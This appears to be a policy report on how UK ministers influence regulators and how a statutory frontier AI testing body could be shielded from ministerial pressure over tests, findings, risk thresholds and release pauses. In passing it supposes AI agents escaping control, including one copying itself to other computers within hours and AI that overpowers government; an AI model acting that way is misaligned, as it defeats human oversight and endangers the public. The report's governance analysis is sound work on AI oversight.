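The medicines regulator's goals are among the most exact. One is to decide 95% of applications for national medicines licences within 210 days. Natural England had until May 2026 to add an "outcome focus" goal to every employee's performance agreement, to encourage a proportionate approach to risk. This would make a ministerial priority part of even junior employees' annual appraisals. The CMA's goals, by contrast, are mostly general promises, such as to consider the costs to business before it starts a new market study.

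One of the Civil Aviation Authority's goals is to support a single project, a new runway at Heathrow, "in line with the Government's objectives", while keeping to its statutory responsibilities. A comparable goal for an AI body might be to support the launch of a particular British model. Barring ministers from naming companies in a formal statement of priorities would achieve little if they could name them in the annual goals.

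It is also unclear how freely regulators accepted the goals. The health department says it "agreed" them with the medicines regulator, while the Department for Work and Pensions is "issuing" them to the Health and Safety Executive. Some entries contain no goals. The FCA's entry refers instead to its remit letters and to twice-yearly performance reviews with a Treasury minister, and the Information Commissioner's Office had not yet agreed any goals.

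Ofgem's entry shows that a regulator can still use a clear statutory objective to justify resisting ministers in public. Ministers would like Ofgem to do more for British suppliers of electrical equipment. The entry records that Ofgem is doing all it can within its statutory duties, and that going further would need explicit instruction from government through the proper legal route.

### The power over the Information Commissioner

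The last Conservative government wanted the Information Commissioner to have something closer to Ofcom's statement of strategic priorities. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have let a minister set out priorities in a statement, unless either House objected. The Commissioner would have had to publish a response to the statement and have regard to it, except in decisions about a particular person, case or investigation.

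Ministers presented this as an open way for an elected government to explain its priorities. Opponents replied that the Commissioner also polices the government, which holds more personal data than almost anyone. A minister whose department was sharing health records could have asked the Commissioner to concentrate on something else, without mentioning any case. There was also a commercial worry, because European companies can send personal data to Britain freely only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate, and that test includes whether the regulator is independent.

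The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour revived much of it as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but left this power out.

An AI body would face a similar conflict. Government departments use frontier models and sign agreements with the companies that make them, so the body might find a serious fault in a system that its sponsor had bought. The exemption for individual cases is worth copying, but it would not stop a minister from steering the body away from the whole subject of AI in government.

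### Money, framework documents and reviews

Budgets are the least visible form of influence, because the motive for a cut is rarely stated. The CMA depends on a settlement with the Treasury for its funding. Its digital markets unit, which oversees the largest technology companies, was supposed to grow to 200 staff. Macfarlanes report that it had 62 by early 2026, 16% fewer than when its new powers took effect a year earlier. The whole CMA was cutting a tenth of its staff, which the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee attributed to a budgeting error. Nothing suggests that ministers meant to weaken the unit, but it can investigate far fewer companies with 62 staff than with 200, and a deliberate cut would have looked much the same from outside.

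Ministers can also attach conditions to funding. The Civil Aviation Authority's goals on drones and flying taxis include milestones that officials will write into its grant agreements. A regulator that misses such a milestone may put its next grant at risk, which makes the goal harder to ignore than an ordinary steer.

A framework document is an agreement between a public body and its sponsor department on matters such as spending limits, pay, reporting and who may approve what. Treasury rules expect most public bodies to have one, and Parliament does not vote on it. Ministers used the CMA's framework document to strengthen the steer. They announced that they would amend it to require the CMA to report on how it had applied the steer, and to collect and publish feedback from businesses and consumers. The CMA thus gained new obligations through a non-binding document, without legislation.

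Sponsor departments also review their public bodies from time to time. A review can expose waste, and it can lead to a new set of objectives, as Ofgem's did in 2026. If a body's officials know a review is coming, they have a reason to avoid annoying the department that will write it.

AISI is already exposed to all of this because it is part of government. Formal independence would change little if the body still had to ask the same department for money every spring. A levy on developers would reduce that dependence, as firms' fees do for the FCA. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a body funded by their fees might worry too much about keeping them in Britain.

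### Is a published steer better than private pressure?

Gurr made the case for publishing steers at his confirmation hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026). He argued that independent experts should decide individual cases, but within a framework set by an elected government. A regulator without a steer has to set its own priorities, which nobody has voted for. He said he had seen "absolutely no interference of any kind" in individual decisions during his year as interim chair.

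Because the steer was published, the MPs who questioned him were able to compare it with the CMA's duties and later recommend that ministers amend it to say that growth must not lead to harmful concentration. A regulator can also respond to a published steer with its own account of what the law requires, as the FCA and Ofgem did.

There is little sign that steers reduce ministers' use of other methods. The CMA had worked under steers for a decade when ministers forced out its chair. Ministers wrote to the FCA informally within weeks of writing to it formally, and Ofcom had a similar experience after its online safety statement. Bates Wells thought in 2025 that ministers were relying on political pressure, and on drawing public attention to senior people, because the growth duty was too weak to produce the results they wanted. A steer can even make private pressure easier, because it gives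 a minister a proper reason to ring a regulator's chair and ask about progress.

A published steer is still useful for requests that ministers are happy to defend in public, such as more work on biological weapons risks. Requests they would be embarrassed to see in print, such as holding back a test result until after a trade visit, need separate rules because a published steer does nothing to stop them.

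### What an Act could do about it

Parliament could make the body publish a log of its contacts with ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) already does this for substantive contacts with Treasury ministers and their advisers while it prepares the official economic forecasts. An AI body's log could cover any letter, meeting or call about its priorities, its findings or the timing of a publication. A deadline of about a month would stop the log from appearing too late to matter. The body would need to leave out secret intelligence, but could still record that a conversation took place and its general subject.

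A log might lead ministers to write less and talk more, and a nervous chair might leave out an awkward call by deciding it was not "substantive". Requiring the minister's private office to keep its own record would help, because the two records could be compared. A director may also hesitate to warn a minister about a half-finished test if the warning will be public within weeks, so the log should note the contact and any request the minister made, but not the technical advice.

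The Act could also forbid the worst kind of pressure, which is ministers trying to influence the findings of individual tests. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 has a similar rule for the courts, under which ministers must not seek to influence particular judicial decisions through any special access to judges. Disputes over the rule would seldom reach court, but a civil servant asked to pass on an improper request could cite it when refusing.

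The chair needs separate protection. openDemocracy reports that the Business and Trade Committee found Gurr fit for the job but complained that he was the only candidate it was asked to consider, which it called "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process". The department rejected the criticism, and the committee had no power to block him. At the OBR, the Commons Treasury Committee must consent before a chancellor can appoint or dismiss the chair. Requiring consent for dismissal would not have protected Bokkerink, because he resigned. An Act would therefore also have to make the minister tell Parliament, whenever a chair left early, whether ministers had asked for the resignation and why.

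The simplest way to limit ministers' influence through funding is to fix the body's budget for several years and give it a right to publish its own estimate of what its duties will cost. Ministers could still give it less than that estimate, but the shortfall would be public, and a select committee could ask which tests the body had dropped as a result.

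## When should ministers be able to give the body binding directions?

A direction is an instruction that a public body must obey because an Act gives a minister the power to issue it. A body that ignores a lawful direction breaks the law, and a court can order it to comply. If the body disagrees with a steer, however, it can explain why and carry on as before.

Ministers should probably be able to order a frontier AI body to run extra tests and, in an emergency, to pause the release of a model. They should have no power over what the body concludes from its tests. Ministers should decide how much risk the public should bear, but in general regulations that Parliament approves rather than in instructions to the body.

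### How existing powers compare

The table compares six powers that ministers already have. It simplifies them, and Parliament has amended several of the Acts, so a drafter would need to work from the text in force.

| Power | What ministers may direct | Individual cases | Publication | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, over the Health and Safety Executive | Most of its functions | Ministers may not direct enforcement in a particular case | Left to ministers | No vote |
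| Energy Act 2013, over the Office for Nuclear Regulation | Most of its functions, with separate provision for national security | Ministers generally may not direct regulatory decisions in a particular case | National security directions can stay secret | No vote |
| Online Safety Act 2023, over Ofcom's codes | Changes to a draft code, for exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations | Codes apply to many companies | Ministers must normally give reasons | Both Houses must approve the changed code |
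| Online Safety Act 2023, in emergencies | Ofcom's priorities for media literacy, and notices that make platforms explain publicly how they are responding to a threat | Ministers can name a platform | Ministers publish reasons, except on national security | No vote |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 | Any of the agency's functions, in the interests of national security | Allowed | Directions can stay secret | No vote |
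| Bank of England Act 1946 | Anything the Treasury thinks necessary in the public interest, except monetary policy | Allowed | Left to the Treasury | No vote |

Under the 1974 Act, a minister could tell the Health and Safety Executive to spend more time on construction, but not to drop its case against a particular builder. Britain has so many building firms that a general instruction seldom decides what happens to any one of them.

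Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If one unreleased model were unusually good at writing computer viruses, a "general" direction about models with that ability would in practice apply only to that model. A rule against directions on individual cases would therefore protect an AI body less than it protects the Health and Safety Executive. Parliament would also need to bar ministers from giving directions on certain subjects altogether.

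The Bank of England Act 1946, which nationalised the Bank, let the Treasury give it directions after consulting the governor. Parliament removed monetary policy from that power in 1998. The Treasury still sets the inflation target, but it cannot order the Bank to cut interest rates before an election. The 1998 Act makes an exception for extreme economic circumstances, when the Treasury can direct monetary policy by order. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used this power in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

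Ministers first wanted a much wider power to demand changes to Ofcom's codes to reflect government policy. They narrowed it after critics said it threatened Ofcom's independence. Ministers are also discouraged from using the narrower power casually because both Houses must vote on the change, so they would have to defend it in public.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest of these bodies to AISI, since it funds risky research and does not regulate anyone. Ministers can direct it only on national security grounds, which are fairly narrow for an agency that supports work on crops or robotics. But almost all the work of an organisation that tests whether models help people make weapons relates to national security. If Parliament copied the ARIA wording, ministers would have close to general control over the AI body and could exercise it in secret.

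### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The newest powers of direction are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of the computer systems behind essential services.

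As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the existing network and information systems regulations to more kinds of company. These include data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt (ten if a company runs the centre only for itself), firms that manage other organisations' IT, companies that remotely control large numbers of devices such as car chargers and heat pumps, and suppliers designated as critical. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, copying both to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to notify any customers probably harmed by an incident, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

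The bill gives ministers two ways to influence the regulators that enforce it. One is a statement of strategic priorities, much like the statements for Ofcom, but it would cover regulators in several industries at once. The minister must consult before designating the statement, the regulators have duties in relation to it, and the minister must publish a report.

The other is a power to give directions when a threat to computer systems puts national security at risk. Ministers could direct regulators as well as regulated companies, and a company's compliance would take priority over other requirements. Regulators would monitor whether companies obeyed, and could gather information, inspect premises and impose penalties. Ministers could forbid a company to disclose a direction. The bill provides for ministers to review directions and lay them before Parliament, though the power to impose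 secrecy implies that Parliament will not see all of them.

Unlike the 1974 Act, the bill is designed for individual cases. That suits its purpose, because if GCHQ discovered that a hostile state had got into one data centre, a minister would want to tell that data centre what to do. The same power would be much riskier over a body whose work is to find things out, because a minister could use it to give directions about an individual test result.

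The bill makes the secretary of state and Ofcom joint regulators for data centres. This would be a poor model for a frontier AI body, because a minister could direct a regulator while sharing its job.

The bill did not originally deal with frontier AI. Westminster Brief records that when an MP asked in May 2026 whether ministers would change it in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, Narayan pointed out that it included data centres and promised to keep the matter under review. By October, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Narayan was promising amendments on loss of control. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that these would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and ensure that someone could properly review the serious incidents.

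An amendment followed on 19 October. The government said the purpose was to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that regulations and a consultation with industry would fill in the detail (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Smith, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Smith also complained that the government had tabled the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, which left about one day to examine it. The promised consultation partly answers this complaint, but neither House can usually amend regulations.

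The bill is close to becoming law. Ministers carried it over into a new parliamentary session, and it returned to the Commons at report stage on 14 May 2026 (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). It reached the Lords on 25 June and began committee stage there on 1 September, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Both Houses must agree the same text before Royal Assent, which ComplianceHub.Wiki expects in late 2026, with most of the new rules taking effect around 2028.

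The bill matters to a frontier AI body because ministers could designate new regulatory authorities under it. If they designated AISI or its successor, both the statement of priorities and the power of direction would apply to at least part of its work. Ministers could then use that power to bypass limits on directions that Parliament had set in the body's founding Act. The founding Act should therefore specify that its limits prevail.

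### What to test

Testing a frontier model and acting on the results involves four separate decisions: what to test, what the tests show, what risk is acceptable and whether to stop a release. Ministers have a good claim to make some of these decisions and a very weak claim to make others.

The body should normally choose its own tests, within any priorities ministers have published, because its researchers know which experiments are feasible and what they can learn from them. But ministers sometimes have urgent questions. Suppose the police found that a criminal gang was using an open-weight model to attack hospitals. A minister should be able to order the body to test that model within days, even if the body had planned other work.

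Ministers would do much less harm by ordering an unnecessary test, which wastes some time, than by forbidding a test that would have revealed a serious risk. The Act could therefore let them add to the body's programme but not remove anything from it.

A hostile minister could still abuse a power to add work. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, and a stream of urgent requests could leave them no time for projects the minister disliked. Parliament could limit ministers to a share of the body's capacity each year, perhaps a tenth, and let the body decide which of its own projects to postpone.

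Ministers would have good reason to stop a test that might endanger people, as AISI's work with Mythos 5 briefly threatened to do in July 2026, or that might expose an intelligence operation. A pause of a few weeks should be enough for the body to improve its containment or redesign the test.

### What the tests show

Whether a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is a question of fact. A minister may have relevant intelligence and should share it, but being elected does not make them better able to answer the question. The Act should therefore exclude the body's findings from every power of direction, as the 1998 Act excludes monetary policy. The exclusion should also cover the body's stated confidence in a finding, because officials can alter what a finding means by changing "likely" to "possible".

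Publication is a more difficult case because a full report on a dangerous model could show criminals which model to use and how. The body would usually leave out such details without being told, but ministers might know of a danger that it had missed. They could have the power to make it withhold specified technical details, or delay a report for a month while the developer fixes the fault. They should not be able to change the report's conclusion or conceal indefinitely that the test took place.

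A minister could misuse even a one-month delay. The month before a product launch, an election or a state visit may be the only time a finding would make a difference. So the body should be able to give its full findings to the regulators and essential services that need them while the minister delays the public version.

### What risk is acceptable

How much extra risk the public should accept is a political choice, so it belongs with ministers, as "Guardrails for growth" recommends.

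A direction is still the wrong way to make it. A direction goes to the body, but developers also need to know the rules, preferably before they spend large sums training a model. Ministers can also issue a direction overnight, whereas regulations that both Houses must approve take longer and apply to everyone.

Regulations have a weakness too. If the body were about to stop a release, ministers could raise the threshold for all models to allow that one. Parliament could prevent this by providing that a looser threshold does not apply to any model already under review. If ministers wanted a stricter threshold to apply to such a model at once, they could use an emergency pause instead.

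### Whether to stop a release

In late summer 2026, some MPs and peers proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, including a "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the proposal on 11 September, telling reporters that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

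The government rejected a "kill switch" because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would "do little to protect you" from systems built in the United States (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting the BBC). A week earlier, ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile unless ministers meant a narrower power, such as keeping a model out of power stations.

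Many of the harms from a dangerous foreign model would depend on what happens in Britain, although the government is right that Britain cannot stop a foreign company from building one. A ban could stop a hospital from giving a faulty AI agent control of its records, and it would give the developer a commercial reason to fix the fault. It would do very little about a model whose weights were already public, so for open-weight models the power to ban them would be useful mainly before release.

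If Parliament creates a power to stop releases, the body should make the initial decision, because it will have done the tests and can apply the approved thresholds to the results. It is harder to decide whether a minister should be able to overrule the body.

British merger law offers a useful precedent. When a merger raises certain public interest concerns, such as the stability of the financial system, a minister can take over the final decision, but must accept the CMA's findings on whether the merger would harm competition. The law could similarly require a minister who wanted an AI model released to accept the body's findings about what the model can do. If the body found that the model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, the minister would have to argue in public for releasing it anyway. There may be good arguments for that, for example if the same model is urgently needed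 to design a vaccine, but few ministers would make them lightly.

The power to pause a release could be easier to use than the power to allow one, because a mistaken pause delays the developer and its customers, but nobody can reverse the mistaken release of a model's weights. A minister with reasonable grounds to fear a serious and imminent threat could order a pause of up to 28 days without waiting for the body. The minister should need the approval of both Houses before overruling a decision by the body to stop a release.

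Pausing a model harms some people. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Britain relies on foreign models to find flaws in its software. For example, Smith describes a flaw in PHP, a language used in most websites, that researchers found with OpenAI's tools. Anyone who pauses a model should therefore consider letting vetted security teams keep using it.

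### The case for ministerial control

The strongest democratic argument for letting ministers direct the body is that somebody must answer to voters for a disaster. If the body allowed a model that helped shut down the electricity grid, voters could remove the government but not the body's chief executive. The government would have little defence if it had known about the danger and lacked the power to act. A minister also has to weigh the body's advice against other things voters care about, such as hospital waiting lists and jobs.

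This supports letting ministers decide what risk is acceptable and giving them a role in stopping releases, but not letting them control the body's findings. A minister who can alter the evidence is harder to hold responsible, because MPs cannot tell whether the minister ignored a warning or never received one.

Ministers also have access to intelligence that a technical body may lack, for example that a foreign state has stolen a model or that a terrorist group is looking for help with a toxin. The usual answer is to give the intelligence to the body's cleared staff and let them use it. This does not work when an ally has forbidden Britain to pass the intelligence on. An allied agency might tell GCHQ about an imminent attack on condition that only a few people know, and the body could not then judge the reason for an urgent pause. This is the strongest case for a binding direction, although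 it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Relations with other governments are another reason to let ministers give binding directions. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British decision to block one of their models would be a diplomatic matter as well as a technical one, and officials who test models are not equipped to negotiate with the White House. AISI's loss of access for 17 days in the autumn showed how quickly the American government can become involved. Muncaster reports that AISI resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after American objections ended.

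The Huawei affair shows how ministers and experts can divide such a decision. In January 2020 ministers allowed the Chinese company a limited role in Britain's 5G networks, despite American objections. In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC then reassessed the security risk, and in July ministers banned telecoms companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment. The NCSC had published its technical reasoning, so the many people who suspected that American pressure had settled the matter could at least see what the NCSC thought had changed.

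### The case against

The main danger is that ministers would suppress or delay findings. They would rarely need to falsify anything, because they could ask for another round of checks, move the publication date or direct the researchers to a different subject. British officials restricted information about BSE in 1987 partly because they were worried about exports, and a minister worried about investment in AI would have a similar motive.

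Some would reply that ministers can do this informally anyway, so a formal power at least makes the pressure visible. The dismissal of the CMA's chair supports that view, since ministers had no power to direct the CMA's decisions on particular mergers and put pressure on its leadership instead. But even an unused power can influence a body. A chief executive who knows that a minister can overrule an awkward decision may avoid making it, and no published record would show this.

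A power of direction would also attract lobbying. A developer that had failed a safety test would need better evidence to persuade the body, but it could try to win over a minister by promising to build a data centre in a marginal constituency. Independent regulators are open to lobbying too, and their staff may hope for jobs with the companies they oversee. But companies have less reason to lobby ministers who cannot change the body's findings.

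Trade talks create a similar problem. Suppose Britain wanted lower tariffs on its cars, and the other government asked for quicker approval of its AI models in return. British negotiators could offer this if ministers had the power to direct the body, but otherwise they could truthfully reply that the decision was not theirs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to make a concession.

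This protection has limits, because the other government could ask Britain to change the law itself, or threaten to withhold its models from British testers. But it would be harder for Britain to give in quietly to either. Ministers who believed a trade agreement was worth a small extra risk could make that case to Parliament when it approved the thresholds.

Parliament should create a small emergency power of direction in advance and leave anything broader to emergency legislation. Critics could argue that ministers need no such power because Parliament can act quickly. In April 2025, MPs and peers met on a Saturday and in one day passed an Act that let ministers give instructions to a steel company. That was fast enough to save a blast furnace, but it might not be fast enough if an AI agent copies itself to other computers within hours, or if an attack begins early on Christmas Day.

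### Safeguards

Every direction should be in writing and give the minister's reasons and the part of the Act that allows it. This requirement changes behaviour. Whitehall already has a similar rule for spending. When a department's most senior official thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value, the official can refuse to proceed without a written direction. If the minister issues one, the official must comply, but the minister takes responsibility, the head of the National Audit Office gets a copy and the department normally publishes it. Ministers sometimes issue these directions, so the rule does not prevent them from acting.

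The AI body should have a chance to advise before the minister decides, even if an emergency allows it only a few hours. It should also be free to publish its disagreement afterwards. The minister could say if they had followed the body's advice, but would have to explain any decision to reject it.

Ministers should publish a direction within about a week and lay it before Parliament. If part of it is sensitive, they could publish the rest. An attacker would learn very little from a notice that "the minister has ordered a 28-day pause for reasons of national security", but MPs would know to start asking questions.

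Time limits matter because emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies. A direction to pause a release could follow the pattern in the Bank of England Act 1998, lapsing after 28 days unless both Houses approved it, and after three months in any case. A longer ban would need an ordinary decision by the body, which the developer could challenge. Ministers should not be able to extend a pause by reissuing the direction on the same facts.

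Some directions will have to be secret. The minister could notify the Intelligence and Security Committee of these. Its members are MPs and peers who examine the work of the intelligence agencies, and they can receive classified material that a select committee overseeing a business department generally cannot. The notice should arrive within 48 hours and include the full direction, the reasons for it and the body's advice.

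The Intelligence and Security Committee has limits as a watchdog. The prime minister nominates its members and can keep sensitive material out of its reports, and its remit might not cover an AI body unless Parliament extended it. Ministers also refused when peers wanted to give it a formal role in overseeing the National Security and Investment Act 2021, arguing that the Commons business committee could do the work. Burnham's government might give the same answer about AI.

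The committee also could not cancel a direction. Parliament could add a stronger check modelled on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a senior judge must approve many of the secret warrants and notices that ministers issue. In urgent cases a warrant can take effect at once, but a judge must review it within three working days. A judge would be poorly placed to decide whether a model was dangerous, but could assess whether the minister had evidence of a real threat and whether a less drastic direction would be enough.

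There should be some public record of even secret directions. Each year the body could publish how many are in force, and ministers could release each direction once the reason for secrecy has passed. The committee should be able to ask every six months whether that reason still applies, because the minister who issued a direction may have the most to lose from its publication.

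## How would different statutory wordings work in practice?

The wording of a founding Act would matter most when a company or a minister put pressure on the body. If public safety were its only objective, the body could not let a dangerous model through to secure an investment, but it could if the Act listed growth and safety as objectives without ranking them. Wording gives less protection against a request to hide a finding, because a minister can often present a diplomatic worry as a matter of national security, and outsiders rarely learn about unpublished findings.

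No court has applied such wording to an AI body, so the outcomes of the invented cases are inferences from how other Acts work.

### What the existing drafts provide

Most of the main proposals for a British AI body list its functions, but none gives it a clear statutory objective. The proposals differ widely on how much power ministers would keep.

The strictest draft is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a campaign group. Its stated purpose is "the effective prevention of the development of artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or getting round the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Developing it would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Parallel Parliament records a supporter of ControlAI's campaign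 for binding rules telling the Lords in June 2026 that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined it.

ControlAI's draft would give all the main powers to the home secretary, and it does not create a body or mention AISI. These powers include giving companies emergency directions lasting up to six months, which the home secretary could renew repeatedly by giving Parliament reasons, without a vote. The home secretary could also designate a public authority to enforce the Act, while keeping the same powers. The draft does not mention growth or innovation, but before giving an emergency direction the home secretary would have to consider its effect on the company's lawful activities and whether a milder measure would be enough.

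ControlAI's earlier plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, assigned these powers to very different bodies. It would have made AISI an independent regulator under DSIT, with authority to "regulate, oversee, and enforce safety standards for frontier AI models". Developers would have needed a licence to train the largest models, and an AI Security Board could have ordered a shutdown. The plan did not specify who would appoint the board or whether a minister could direct it.

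Lord Holmes's bill covers AI across the whole economy. The November 2023 text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would create an AI Authority with 11 functions, such as making sure that other regulators "take account of AI" and helping innovators to get products to market. None of the functions is testing frontier models. The Authority would have no objective, only a duty to have regard to a long, unranked list of principles. The list includes "safety, security and robustness", but also whether a restriction "enhances UK international competitiveness", and few safety rules would do that.

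One clause would let ministers change the Authority's functions and principles if both Houses approved. Under the same clause, the minister "may dissolve the AI Authority" after consultation, which on a literal reading would not need a vote. Holmes kept this power in the bill when he reintroduced it in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority was introduced*. The bill got no further than its first reading, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* shows.

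Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, wanted to protect AISI from that kind of power. He told the June debate that a future government could repurpose the institute "overnight" or close it. His bill would have made AISI an independent statutory body that tested advanced AI before and after release and advised the government and Parliament, but it was not drawn in the ballot for private members' bills. He described the body's functions but not an objective, and he did not explain what "independent" would stop a minister from doing. He has also tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would name AISI in the clause on digital service providers without giving it a purpose.

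The Tony Blair Institute comes closer to specifying one. It wants AISI to have "operational freedom and limited political control", and to test models where this advances scientific understanding. It suggests the National Data Guardian as a precedent. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, but has no regulatory powers. The Institute also warns against defining AISI's role "solely in national-security terms". But "limited" control could mean anything from a yearly ministerial letter to a power of direction. And if advancing science were the body's only objective, it could find that a model was dangerous and meet that objective by publishing the finding, without acting to reduce the danger.

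According to SCL, ministers intended in January 2025 to introduce a statute "aimed at strengthening" AISI's "voluntary collaboration role with AI developers". When a peer asked that October whether AISI would get binding powers, the minister stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" in an answer published by UK Parliament. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain could not rely "solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. That is a good argument for making the body independent of developers, but it does not settle how independent the body should be of ministers.

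### Three illustrative packages

The model clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill. A real Act would also need definitions, rules on appointments and much else. All three packages start with the same two functions:

> The Body may test frontier AI models, and may publish its findings or share them with others. The Body may by notice delay or prevent the release of a model in the United Kingdom.

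Without the second clause, the body could only test and advise.

Package A makes public safety the only objective:

> A1. The Body must exercise its functions in the way it considers best calculated to protect the public from serious harm caused by frontier AI.
>
> A2. A duty in any other Act to promote, or have regard to, economic growth does not apply to the Body.
>
> A3. The Secretary of State may give the Body a direction only where necessary in the interests of national security. The Body must comply with any such direction.

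Package B has two main objectives, a secondary one and a statement of priorities like Ofcom's:

> B1. The Body's main objectives are to protect the public from serious harm caused by frontier AI, and to protect national security.
>
> B2. So far as is compatible with its main objectives, the Body must facilitate innovation in artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom.
>
> B3. The Secretary of State may designate a statement of strategic priorities. The Body must have regard to it.

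Ministers could not direct the body under package B. But the package does not exclude the growth duty, so a minister could still apply that duty to the body by order.

Package C has an unranked list:

> C1. In exercising its functions the Body must promote public safety, national security, innovation, economic growth and the international competitiveness of the United Kingdom.
>
> C2. The Secretary of State may give the Body directions of a general character about the exercise of its functions. The Body must comply with them.

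Parliament used the phrase "directions of a general character" when it nationalised industries after the Second World War. This wording lets a minister set policy for the body but not decide individual cases.

### A dangerous model and a large investment

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model in Britain in three weeks. It has promised to spend £4 billion on British data centres. The body's tests show that the model would give a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon. The developer disputes the result and hints that it might build the data centres elsewhere.

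The table assumes that the body can stop a release.

| Package | The body must | It may | It may not | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety only | Do what it thinks will best protect the public | Allow a limited release if that is just as safe as a ban | Accept more risk to secure the investment | The developer, over a ban; campaigners, over a release |
| B: safety and security first | Put both main objectives ahead of innovation, and consider the minister's priorities | Choose the option that is best for innovation among those that are equally safe | Let innovation outweigh safety or security | The developer, which could also argue that the body missed a safe option that was better for innovation; campaigners, over a release |
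| C: unranked list | Consider everything on the list and obey any general direction | Ban the model or let it go ahead | Ignore the test result | The developer or campaigners, both with weak cases |

Under package A, the body could take the £4 billion investment into account only if it affected safety. For example, a developer with staff and data centres in Britain might be easier to inspect and sue. That is a respectable argument, but if the body used it to justify releasing this model, a judge would probably suspect that the money was the real reason.

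Packages A and B would usually produce the same ban, but they might differ on exceptions. Vaccine researchers may want the abilities that make the model dangerous. Under package B, the body would have to look for a safe way to let them use the model, perhaps on secure computers with vetted staff. Under package A, it could do this but would have less reason to try. A statement of priorities asking for "timely access to new models" would not change the result, because the body would not have to follow it.

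Under package C, the body could lawfully approve the model, concluding that the developer's filters were good enough and that £4 billion was too much to lose, or ban it. The developer would therefore have good reason to lobby both the chair and the minister. The minister could not order the body to approve this model, but could direct it to limit every delay to 14 days. That direction would be general in form even if only one model was waiting.

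With three weeks to go, the developer would probably ask a court to suspend the ban until a full hearing. The judge would weigh lost sales against the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, and few judges would take that risk. Even if the developer won the full case, the court would usually order the body to decide again, and the body could reach the same conclusion with better reasons. The developer's best hope would be to show that the body had ignored important evidence, such as the developer's own tests.

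If the body approved the model under package C, campaigners might have a stronger legal challenge under the Human Rights Act than under the founding Act. The body would know about the danger from its own tests, so its duty to protect life could apply. That duty would exist under all three packages, but a court would overrule the experts only if the danger were unusually clear.

### A finding held back during trade talks

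Now suppose the body has found that users can easily trick a popular foreign model into helping them attack water companies. The developer's home government is negotiating a trade agreement with Britain. A minister rings the body's chair and asks them to delay the report until the talks end in ten weeks.

| Package | The body must | It may | It may not | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
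| A: safety only | Decide what would best protect the public, and obey any valid national security direction | Wait while the developer fixes the fault | Wait in order to help the talks | Campaigners, journalists or water companies, over the delay; the body, over a direction |
| B: safety and security first | Make its own decision after considering the published priorities | Wait if it thinks publication would damage national security | Treat the minister's request as an order | Campaigners, journalists or water companies, though judges defer on national security |
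| C: unranked list | Consider everything on the list and obey any general direction on publication | Agree to wait for the sake of growth | Treat a request about one report as a binding direction | Campaigners, journalists or water companies, with a weak case |

Under Package A, the minister could not use clause A3 just to help a trade agreement. But if the other government also shared intelligence with Britain, the minister could argue that a quarrel over the report would put that sharing at risk, and a judge would probably defer to the minister. To close this gap, Parliament would have to exclude the body's findings from clause A3.

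Under package B, the minister could not order the body to delay telling the public, but a chair who wanted to avoid a row could lawfully agree to a delay. Clause B1 ranks national security equally with public safety, so the chair could decide that good relations with an ally justified waiting ten weeks. A narrower objective, "to protect national security against threats from frontier AI", would remove that justification, because a diplomatic quarrel is not a threat from AI.

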